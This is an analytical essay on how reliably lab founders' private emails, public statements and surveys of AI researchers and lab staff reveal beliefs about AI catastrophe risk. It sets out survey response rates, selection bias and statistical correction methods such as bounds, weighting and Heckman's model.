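| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman | One person might become a dictator by controlling AGI | Resisting Musk's demand for control |
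| January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | Arguing for a large expansion |
| February 2018 | Zilis to Musk | A good future is very unlikely unless someone slows Hassabis down | Urging Musk to act |

These people plainly discussed catastrophe with one another years before ChatGPT existed, when OpenAI had a few dozen employees and nothing to sell. That counts against the idea that AI companies invented the danger to market their products. (It doesn't rule out that they later found it useful.)

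None of the remarks is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom). The closest is a February 2016 email in which Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He was forecasting a competitor's success, not a catastrophe, though he wrote to Brockman three days later that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

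Much of the fear in the emails is about particular people. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all worried about Hassabis, and Brockman and Sutskever later worried about Musk too. Fearing that a rival will use AI to rule the world gives someone a much stronger reason to build it first than fearing that AI will kill everyone no matter who builds it. The founders had both fears, and the first seems to have driven more of their decisions.

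### Private does not mean candid

People write private messages to get things, as the last column of the table shows. Brockman's sentence about everyone dying is probably the starkest in the collection. He wrote it a few hours after Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing. Brockman's reply laid out a plan to win Musk back, and the sentence comes in a part headed "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He may well have meant every word. But in the same email he claimed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, so the sentence makes him seem much more pessimistic when read alone.

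The founders also held things back from one another. In the September 2017 email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had kept quiet about important concerns because they were afraid of losing them as partners, and admitted that they "did not speak our full truth during the negotiation". If four founders who had worked together for nearly two years couldn't be frank by email, we shouldn't assume a private message shows what its writer really thinks.

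Witnesses at the trial spoke under oath, but also in public and with billions of dollars at stake, and Musk and Altman each said what his case required. Musk presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI countered that he had been fine with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful.

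Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, and that Musk had created chaos among the company's executives. Testimony kept returning to whether the two men were trustworthy and how they managed people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati's testimony is a reason to be cautious about Altman's public statements in general, but it doesn't show whether he overstates or understates the danger of AI.

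### The same people in private and in public

A better test is to compare what a person wrote privately with what they said publicly at about the same time. There are enough documents to do this for Altman and Musk.

In 2015 Altman sounded more alarmed in public than in private, which is the opposite of what Coxon described. In February he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in June he made his public remark about the end of the world. In May he wrote privately to Musk that since nobody could stop AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should launch a "Manhattan Project for AI".

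Musk had been warning about AI for at least a year, so Altman had no need to tell him it was dangerous, and his not doing so doesn't show that his public alarm was an act. In November Altman privately proposed that the new lab's bylaws require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' contracts mention the rule. He would have had little reason to restrict himself this way if he thought the danger was imaginary, though the proposal may also have pleased Musk, whose money he wanted.

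Altman chose when to make his worries public. In June he suggested waiting until the lab was under way to release a letter about regulation, with a message saying he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He had already planned the letter but wanted it to look like a product of the new project. That is ordinary public relations, and it shows that outsiders can't reliably tell from announcements when an executive began to worry.

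At first, Musk's private words closely matched his public ones. In 2014 he publicly called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in a private email to Altman in November 2015 he used almost the same phrase but added "potentially". He also wrote in the email that if he really believed this, "action should follow belief".

He then became milder in public. A few weeks after that email, he and Altman were drafting the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's launch announcement. In his draft, Musk wrote about benefiting humanity and not concentrating power, but didn't mention extinction or any other catastrophe. He told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In April 2016, The New York Times asked for his reaction after Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears "hysterical". In the answer he sent to his aide, Musk called powerful technology a double-edged sword and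 recommended caution. This softening is close to what Coxon says executives do with the press.

Musk and Altman show opposite patterns, and two people are far too few to show which is more common. Their audience seems to explain how alarmed they sounded better than any general tendency to exaggerate or understate. Altman sounded most alarmed when writing for the public as a commentator, and Musk sounded mildest when trying to recruit researchers or answering a charge of hysteria.

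A third comparison involves openness. When Hassabis complained that open-sourcing AI was dangerous, Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Two months later, a fact-checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman, who had received Sutskever's email, drafted an answer saying it might one day be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology right away. He was willing to acknowledge the danger publicly, but his draft didn't mention recruitment.

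All of these comparisons use emails from 2015 and 2016, when OpenAI was either a proposal or a small laboratory. We can't infer from them whether executives in 2026 are more frightened than they admit, because the people involved have since become far richer and now answer to investors and governments that hardly noticed them then.

### How a lawsuit picks its documents

The central question in Musk's case was whether OpenAI had breached its duty to use charitable assets for the purposes in its charter, according to Local News Matters, so the lawyers mostly wanted documents about money, control and promises. techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a copy of Field's list with later additions, describes 39 exhibits released on 1 May. About 25 concern donations, tax returns or the rent on an office building. Only one, the exchange that Hassabis's email started, is mainly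 about whether AI might be dangerous.

The founders may still have thought about the danger often. If an executive wrote 200 messages about extinction over three years, and 20 of them also discussed the company's structure, a search for messages about structure would find those 20 and miss the other 180. Those 20 would also be unrepresentative, because people who mention extinction while arguing about board seats are often using it to support their side, as in Brockman's email to Musk.

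The judge narrowed the subject further after Musk repeatedly referred to the *Terminator* films, telling the court, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case", according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, objected that "we all could die because of AI", she replied that his client was building a company in the same field, and that plenty of people probably didn't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either. The danger still came up repeatedly in testimony, as The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reported, but neither side could build its case on it.

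Each side also chose the passages that helped it. One of Musk's filings quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused him of cherry-picking and printed the surrounding notes, in which Musk asked how to move from a non-profit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a corporation. The longer extract does change the meaning, but OpenAI chose that extract too and highlighted the parts it liked. It had also earlier published its own selection of Musk's emails.

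Brockman's journal might have been the best evidence, because he had nobody to impress in it. The passages both sides published are about whether to set up a for-profit company and whether he and his colleagues wanted Musk to leave. If Brockman also wrote about how likely he thought AI was to kill everyone, neither side had a legal reason to publish it.

Musk and OpenAI each claimed in their legal fight to be the true guardian of the safety mission, so each would have benefited from an email in which the other dismissed the danger. Musk's lawyers could have used one to argue that Altman had never meant his promises, and OpenAI's lawyers could have used one to show that Musk's concern was insincere. The published emails from 2015 to early 2018 contain no such message from either man. The absence of such messages usually shows very little, but here opponents with access to the files had a strong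 motive to publish any they found. This is fairly good evidence that neither Altman nor Musk privately dismissed the danger in writing in those years, though it doesn't show how great they thought the danger was.

Some material stays hidden even after a trial. Many of the emails have blacked-out names and paragraphs. For example, the sender's name is missing from the archive's copy of the warning to Musk about open-source AI, and only the trial exhibit identified him as Hassabis. Judges also exclude certain kinds of evidence. The Next Web reported that Gonzalez Rogers did not let the jury see a text message from Musk because it was part of an attempt to settle the case.

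People write less down when they expect others to read their messages. When Zilis urged Musk in 2018 to slow Hassabis's progress, Musk doubted he could and suggested talking by phone. When Musk asked Zuckerberg in 2025 about making a joint bid for OpenAI's intellectual property, Zuckerberg wanted to discuss it live. Zilis also passed on a rumour that some people at DeepMind were meeting in a London coffee shop without their phones. In each case, the written record leaves out the discussion an outsider would most want to read. Lab executives now know that a diary can end up in court, so their later emails will probably be less frank than those from 2015.

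Court records and leaks miss different things. A leaker usually acts alone and picks something newsworthy, most often a message that thousands of colleagues could already see. A court can compel the release of messages between two or three founders, including dull ones that no reporter would want, and an opponent can challenge a misleading extract. But lawyers choose documents for their bearing on a legal claim, and the documents are old by the time anyone else reads them. Most of the important emails in Musk's case were eight to eleven years old when the trial began, whereas a leaked memo may be a day old. Court documents also come mainly from the people in the dispute. Hassabis appears only because he wrote to Musk, and the exhibits contain nothing about what Amodei tells his co-founders in 2026. Outsiders may have to wait for someone to sue Anthropic to read those messages, which by then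 would probably no longer reflect his views.

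## Surveys of AI researchers and lab staff

A survey can reach an engineer who would never resign in public, leak a memo or end up in a lawsuit. Answering takes a few minutes and usually doesn't require a name. People still choose whether to answer, so some selection effect remains, but it should be much smaller. If 20% of a company's staff are worried, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, 33% of the responses will come from worried people, whereas 88% of the leavers who spoke in the worked example were worried.

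The remaining error is nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. A more basic problem for studying AI labs is that the large surveys about catastrophe mostly reached people who work outside the labs, and a large survey of lab staff was about the economy.

### Anthropic's poll of its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its employees about the future of AI, and the polling company Morning Consult put most of the same questions to 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers. The staff poll ran from 9 to 12 August and drew 1,334 responses from all departments, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the findings.

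Roughly a quarter of Anthropic's staff answered the poll, based on the headcount of about 5,300 that EconoTimes reported seven weeks later. Two and a half times as many Anthropic employees answered it as had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of its first day, two weeks before the poll. Many of the respondents presumably never sign public statements.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
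|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of their current work | 5% | Over half |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

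(The American figures for working time and current work cover people with jobs, and the figure for time saved covers people who use AI at work. For the last row, Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model.)

The survey covered what AI can do, how fast organisations will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it saves and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. It did not cover catastrophic risk, so the results give no p(doom) for Anthropic's staff, though they are relevant to one of the beliefs behind such an estimate.

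Most arguments for catastrophe begin with AI becoming extremely capable within a few years, and 91% of the employees who answered seem to accept something close to that. Those who disagree about p(doom) probably disagree about a later step, such as whether people will be able to control these systems. The 91% figure doesn't show whether employees expect a catastrophe, because a Nobel-level discovery could also be a cure for a disease, and a workforce of optimists, of frightened people, or of both could have produced the same result.

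Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. They concluded that staff and the public probably share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of what AI can do. That is plausible, since Anthropic's employees use the strongest models all day. But Schneider's attraction stage could produce the same gap, because someone who expected rapid progress in 2024 had more reason to apply to Anthropic than someone who thought AI was a fad. A single poll can't separate what people learned at the company from what they believed when they joined.

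The two columns aren't perfectly comparable either. As Park explains, American adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Employees had no such option but could skip a question, and only 1,093 of the 1,334 answered every question used in the economic model. Sacher and colleagues also left the staff results unweighted, so if engineers were more likely to respond than salespeople, the totals give engineers' views too much weight.

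Anthropic got more than 1,300 answers in four days, and a question about p(doom) would have taken each person about a minute. But outsiders can't use Milgrom's argument to infer from the lack of a published figure that the figure is bad unless they know the company has asked that question.

### Twenty-three answers at Conjecture

Conjecture, a much smaller London start-up that works on AI alignment, did survey its employees, in April 2023, and received 23 responses. It asked them to estimate the probability of "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 70% and the mean was 59%. For a second question, which covered every way AI might cause such an outcome, including deliberate misuse by people, the median was 80% and the mean was 71%.

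The questions had no deadline, which a few respondents found difficult, and one person rejected the premise. The survey includes nobody from the leading labs, since Conjecture wasn't one of them.

The Conjecture survey illustrates how much results depend on the workplace. Conjecture's founders set it up specifically to work on alignment because they thought dangerous AI might arrive soon, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was known for his pessimism. People who thought the danger was 2% would have had little reason to apply. The same numbers from Meta would be far more informative, because few people join Meta out of fear of extinction.

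Six months later, the research group AI Impacts asked several hundred researchers from across the field a nearly identical question about inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 70% at Conjecture.

### What 2,778 researchers answered when asked about extinction

AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 is probably the most widely quoted source on what AI researchers think about extinction. The group invited everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people answered. Researchers at the big labs publish there, so some will have taken part, but the headline results don't separate them from other respondents. The survey excluded lab staff who don't publish, such as salespeople, recruiters and many engineers.

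Respondents didn't all see the same question about extinction. AI Impacts assigned them at random to one of three versions.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |

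The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, the threshold for "worried" in the worked example.

In the last row, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each group saw only one version of the question. But if adding a specific mechanism to the question can double the typical answer, many respondents probably didn't have a settled number in mind before they read it. At Conjecture, where the same people answered both questions, the broader one got the higher median.

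I think the answers are still informative, since a researcher who wavers between 5% and 10% clearly doesn't put the risk at 0.01%. But that wavering suggests that a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys could easily come from the wording, so anyone comparing lab staff with other researchers should ask both groups exactly the same question.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, make a more basic criticism of AI Impacts' survey. They think it treated researchers as experts with special insight into the future, which they may not have, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. A question that names human extinction also gives respondents no way to describe the dangers of AI in quite different terms. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

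### What 3,718 researchers wrote when nobody mentioned it

A University College London survey asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI papers posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 wrote an answer to this question.

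The researchers read the answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of them.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
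| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

About 126 people named something like extinction, fewer than named hype. One respondent wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and then turned to how people use much stupider AI. Another had no worries because "it's just a software".

The 3.4% depends on how answers were sorted into categories. An answer about humans' eventual disempowerment went into "disempowerment", though AI Impacts treats permanent disempowerment as equivalent to extinction in its question. Someone who wrote that AGI was coming and that "we are not ready in terms of safety" went into "safety", although Daniel Kokotajlo gave nearly the same reason for leaving OpenAI. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. That is an upper limit for this group of worries because some answers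 fall into more than one category. It also overstates worry about catastrophe, because a person can worry about alignment without expecting anything worse than bad automated decisions. The share of researchers whose main worry was some form of catastrophe might be anywhere from 3% to 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues think the low figure helps correct a public debate dominated, in their view, by a few powerful voices. They think most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people deploy it. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equaled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

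### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The two surveys seem to contradict each other. Half of the researchers in one gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable outcome, while about 3% of researchers in the other mentioned such an outcome.

But 3% is the share of people who raised a subject and 5% is a typical probability estimate, and the two can vary almost independently. Suppose 100 homeowners answer an open question about what worries them most in their house. Most will write about damp, the boiler or the mortgage, and perhaps three will write about fire. If someone then asks all 100 for the chance that their house will ever have a serious fire, the median answer might well be 5%. That would be the median if everyone answered 5%, and it would still be the median if the three who mentioned fire answered 60% instead.

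The open question also allowed only one answer. A researcher with a p(doom) of 5% might easily write "misinformation", because that harm is already happening and extinction probably never will. She would then be among the half who would put the chance at 5% or more, but not among the 3%.

A 5% chance of human extinction would be a far greater risk than any from fake videos, so one might expect it to come to mind first for someone who really believes in it. One possible explanation is that asking the question partly produces the 5%. Someone who has never considered the matter may feel that 0% would be arrogant and 50% absurd, and so write 5%. The effect of wording in AI Impacts' survey gives this explanation some support. Another possibility is that people sincerely hold such beliefs without thinking about them much, as Coxon suggested of many people at OpenAI. Each explanation is probably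 true of some researchers.

The measures are relevant to different claims about lab staff. A researcher with a p(doom) of 5% would have to agree with Coxon that AI *could* kill everyone, so AI Impacts' results suggest that many AI researchers, inside and outside the labs, held a mild version of that belief in 2023. The open-ended question better indicates how many people seriously worry about it, and probably few across the field did in 2024.

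### Are lab researchers different from academics?

Only 23% of respondents to the London survey, about 980 people, worked in industry or government. The published results don't separate out those who worked at leading labs. There were probably few, because "industry" includes banks, carmakers and any other business whose staff write papers about AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in firms were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%). None of the industry respondents seem to have named environmental damage, compared with 2% at universities. Industry respondents were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues do not list existential risk among the differences between sectors, but with samples this size they could not have distinguished a gap of less than about 1.5 percentage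 points from chance. Industry researchers may therefore have been slightly more or less inclined to mention extinction, but a large difference would probably have been noticeable.

Beliefs about AGI made more difference than the type of employer. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The Anthropic poll suggests that lab researchers are more convinced than others that very powerful AI is coming. If so, the share of them who would name extinction is probably higher than the 3% for the field.

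The same people were also much more likely to think that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Believing in AGI can just as easily make someone impatient for it as afraid of it, and a lab probably employs plenty of people of both kinds.

In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers about AI automating AI research. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 counted such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that it would set off explosive progress, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster.

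Twenty of the 25 researchers (80%) called automated research a serious risk. If they had been drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 60% to 93%. But the interviewers sought prominent people and came to talk about automated research, so a high share is to be expected. None of these figures is an estimate of p(doom). The choice of interviewees and topic is less likely to explain the disagreement between labs and universities, because the same interviewers asked both groups about the same subject.

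It also fits a survey, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That view would have been unusual among the Anthropic employees who answered the August poll, but they answered after much more progress in AI, and they were asked about Nobel-level discoveries, which isn't quite the same as asking about AGI.

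O'Donovan and colleagues expected their results to fit an idea from the sociology of science, "distance lends enchantment", which holds that the people nearest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away because they know how messy it is. They conclude that their results support this, since researchers' opinions varied more than the public debate suggests. But more than three-quarters of their respondents worked at universities, which by 2024 were a step away from the strongest models. In the interviews, by contrast, people at the labs were more convinced of explosive progress than people further away.

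Academics and lab staff may differ partly because they see different AI systems. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most useful for research to themselves. If they are right, academics will judge AI by older models than lab staff use, and surveys of the wider field will become a worse guide to what lab staff believe.

For now, a survey of the field probably underestimates how seriously lab researchers take the possibility of catastrophe, because a larger share of them than of the field accept its first premise. It may not underestimate worry among lab staff in general. Many of them work in sales or similar jobs, and a survey of people who write AI papers can't show what those employees think.

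### A majority for slowing down

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced models). According to the article's summary, this is a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

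In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed than the one at the time, 27% chose the same speed, and 38% chose a faster one. More than half supported slowing down in the survey three years later, but this may not show that support grew. Preferring a slower pace isn't quite the same as wanting somebody to impose one, and two surveys that recruit different people can differ by that much even if nobody has changed their mind. Still, a rise would be unsurprising after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

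"Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a permanent halt with people who would accept a few extra months of testing. Many of the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" didn't want a pause, though they might choose "slow down" in a survey. As Maya showed, someone can oppose a slowdown and still have a high p(doom).

Applying the figure to lab staff requires care, because a slowdown would affect them differently. If the leading companies waited a year, a lab employee might lose a lot of money and see a rival benefit, while a university researcher would lose little and might even welcome the chance to catch up. If both groups held the same beliefs about the danger, lab staff would probably support a slowdown less. Equal support would therefore suggest that lab staff are, if anything, more worried than academics.

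### Who didn't answer

Most of the people invited to these surveys didn't take part.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | About 5,300, if everyone was eligible | 1,334 | About 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 7,595 people who started, 5,318 finished, and the analysis leaves out some of the finished responses. They note that another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, had a rate of about 8%, so theirs isn't unusual for the field.

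A low response rate is a reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself make a result wrong. The error has two parts:

error = share who didn't answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who didn't)

If the people who didn't take part have the same opinions as those who did, a 4% response rate does no harm. If they differ, a low response rate means that nearly all of the difference ends up as error. For example, if 3.4% of the London respondents named existential risk but 6% of the others would have done so, the true figure for everyone invited would be 5.9%, because 96% of them aren't in the analysis. The survey's figure would be too low by almost the whole difference between the two groups.

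AI Impacts tried to keep strong feelings about extinction from affecting who took its survey. It revealed as little as possible about the content until people had agreed to take part. It also checked whether respondents were unusual and found no significant bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but such checks can only compare respondents and non-respondents on traits the researchers already know, such as the country they work in or how often they are cited. Two professors of the same age in the same department can have p(doom)s of 1% and 40%, and the researchers don't know the p(doom)s of people who didn't respond.

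Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. If many researchers who think the risk is small declined for the same reason, the survey would have overstated how worried the field is.

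We can't tell how many did, because people who ignore an invitation rarely explain why, but we can estimate how much it would matter. If researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share of such researchers would be roughly a quarter to a third, instead of the 38% to 51% that AI Impacts found. That would be a serious error, but it would still leave thousands of the people invited with a p(doom) of 10% or more. For the true share to be below 5%, the worried researchers would have to have been at least 12 times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe because AI Impacts didn't advertise the survey's subject.

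The London survey could have the opposite bias. Many of its questions were about topics such as copyright, explanations of AI decisions and the influence of technology companies, which researchers whose main fear is extinction may have found irrelevant. Nearly a third of the people who started the survey didn't finish. Even if researchers who would have named existential risk were half as likely as others to finish, though, their true share would still be less than 7%. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely, since people who enjoy answering questions like theirs may not be typical of the field.

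Staff answering an employer's own poll may also wonder who will see their answers. That hardly matters for a question about Nobel-level discoveries, but an employee with a p(doom) of 40% might prefer to skip a question about it. Some survey designs protect respondents from this kind of exposure.

Anthropic's poll was also open for only four days in August, when some staff would have been on holiday or too busy to notice it. People who are enthusiastic about AI may have been quicker to answer, so the 91% could be far too high. But suppose, as a fairly extreme assumption, that the three-quarters who didn't answer were no more confident than the American public, and only 39% of them expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A majority of all staff, 52%, would still have expected it.

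## Ways to correct the estimate

The check on Anthropic's 91% figure counted everyone who hadn't replied to the poll as giving a pessimistic answer. The economist Charles Manski developed a general version of this method in 1989. An analyst calculates the result for every answer the missing people could have given and reports the full range.

### The lowest and highest possible answers

In an invented example, 15% of a company's staff answer a survey, and half of those are worried. So at least 7.5% of all staff are worried. If everyone who didn't answer is calm, the share stays at 7.5%, and if they are all worried, it rises to 92.5%. These are the bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data without assumptions about the people who didn't answer:

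lowest = share who answered × share of them who are worried

highest = lowest + share who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' survey answered, and on one version of the question, 51% of them put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 93%, depending on how the others would have answered. The same calculation puts the share of Anthropic's staff who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 between 23% and 98%.

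Surveying more people at the same response rate wouldn't help. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the method to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, answered by 1,532 people, about 1.4% of the voters called. The usual calculation gives Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-candidate vote, give or take 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the other 98.6% of voters called, the estimate is 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points, and that margin would be just as wide with an unlimited number of respondents. The statistician William Cochran considered similar bounds in 1953 but abandoned them as too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

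Bounds become more useful when someone adds an explicit assumption. If between 30% and 70% of the people who didn't answer the Times poll favoured Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. In the invented company, if the share of worried people among staff who didn't answer is within 20 points of the share among those who did, between 33% and 67% of all staff are worried. If we assume instead that worried staff are between one and five times as likely as others to answer, the range is 17% to 50%. A sceptic who thinks five is too low can try another number and see how much the range changes.

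Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the possible range to pollsters who must give a single figure, because it limits the worst possible error. It would be a bad headline number, though, because with a 15% response rate and no other assumptions, it falls between 42.5% and 57.5% whatever the respondents said.

Letters need a different calculation, since nobody can sign to say they disagree. Suppose 400 of a company's 5,000 staff sign one. If they all mean it, support is at least 8%, but it could be as high as 100%. To get a lower upper limit, we have to assume what share of supporters signed. If at least one in five did, there are at most 2,000 supporters, or 40% of staff.

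The table applies the same made-up assumption to the real "Pacing the Frontier" signature counts that thezvi reproduced. Each range covers two ways of counting staff, by LinkedIn profiles and by reported headcount.

| Company | Lowest possible support | Highest, if at least one supporter in five signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 49–52% |
| OpenAI | 3–8% | 17–39% |
| Google / DeepMind | 2–4% | 10–18% |

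Google's staff look less supportive than Anthropic's, but a signing rate of one in five supporters may be too high for a company that hadn't endorsed the letter. If only one in 20 supporters at Google signed, the upper limit on support there rises to between 39% and 71%.

These are also bounds on support for the letter, which isn't the same as worry. If we assume that at least one in five worried employees signed, the upper bound also applies to worry, because the worried signatories can't outnumber all the signatories. On that assumption, at most about half of Anthropic's staff were worried in July 2026. The share could be much smaller, because people with a low p(doom) could sign too, so the lower bound doesn't apply to worry.

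### Letting one person stand for several

Pollsters usually correct for nonresponse by weighting the responses they get. They estimate each group's response rate and weight each respondent by its inverse, so someone from a group with a 10% response rate counts as ten people.

In a hypothetical company with 600 engineers and 400 salespeople, 180 engineers answer a survey and 72 of them are worried. Only 40 salespeople answer, and four of them are worried. The raw share of worried respondents is 76 out of 220, or 35%. But each engineer who answered represents 3.3 engineers and each salesperson represents ten, so the weighted estimate is 240 worried engineers and 40 worried salespeople, or 28% of the company. Anthropic left the results of its own poll unweighted, but it could weight them this way by comparing the respondents' departments with its payroll.

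Weighting works if, within each group, the people who answer have the same views as those who don't. If the engineers who answered think about catastrophe more than those who didn't, the weighted estimate of 28% is still too high.

This assumption can fail badly, as a Norwegian survey shows. In spring 2020, Statistics Norway asked a random sample of adults how the pandemic lockdown had affected their work, and 47% completed the survey. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compares respondents with the rest of the sample, using the agency's official records of everyone's jobs and earnings. Respondents were more likely to have a job and earned more. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status often increased the error. In one group, the survey overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and by 4.6 points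 after it.

Most surveys have no such records to check against, and no official register contains anyone's p(doom).

In principle, the same method could correct public statements by weighting each speaker by the inverse of their chance of being heard. In the worked example of a company with 1,000 staff, a worried employee had a 1.5% chance of leaving and speaking in a given year, so each one who does should count as about 67 people. An unworried employee had a 0.05% chance and should count as 2,000. On average this gives the right answer, 200 worried and 800 unworried. But in two years out of three no unworried leaver speaks, and the estimate is that everyone is worried. In a year when one does, the estimate is 2,000 unworried people, twice the company's total staff.

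Anyone using these weights must also know already how much worry affects speaking, which is usually the thing in dispute.

### Heckman's two equations

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), the economist James Heckman proposed a simple way to estimate that effect from the data and correct for it. He was studying women's work, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, and the others might have earned quite different amounts. For lab staff, making a public statement corresponds to having a job, and the level of worry corresponds to the wage.

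The model has one equation for how worried a person is and another for how inclined they are to speak:

worry = what known traits predict + everything else that affects worry

W = βx + u

inclination to speak = what known traits predict + effect of something that matters only for speaking + everything else that affects speaking

S = γx + δz + v

Here x stands for traits such as job and seniority, and z might be whether a contract forbids the person to criticise the company. The coefficients β, γ and δ measure how much each factor matters. Outsiders learn W only for people who speak, meaning those whose S is above zero.

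The selection effect comes from the correlation between u and v, written ρ. If ρ is zero, people who speak are as worried as similar people who don't, and there is nothing to correct. If it is positive, speakers are more worried than their silent colleagues. Heckman's model assumes that u and v follow a joint bell curve, which gives

average worry of speakers = βx + ρσλ

where σ measures how widely u varies. The last factor, λ, depends only on how rare speaking is. It is 0 if everyone speaks, about 0.8 if half do, 1.4 if a fifth do and 2.1 if one in 20 does.

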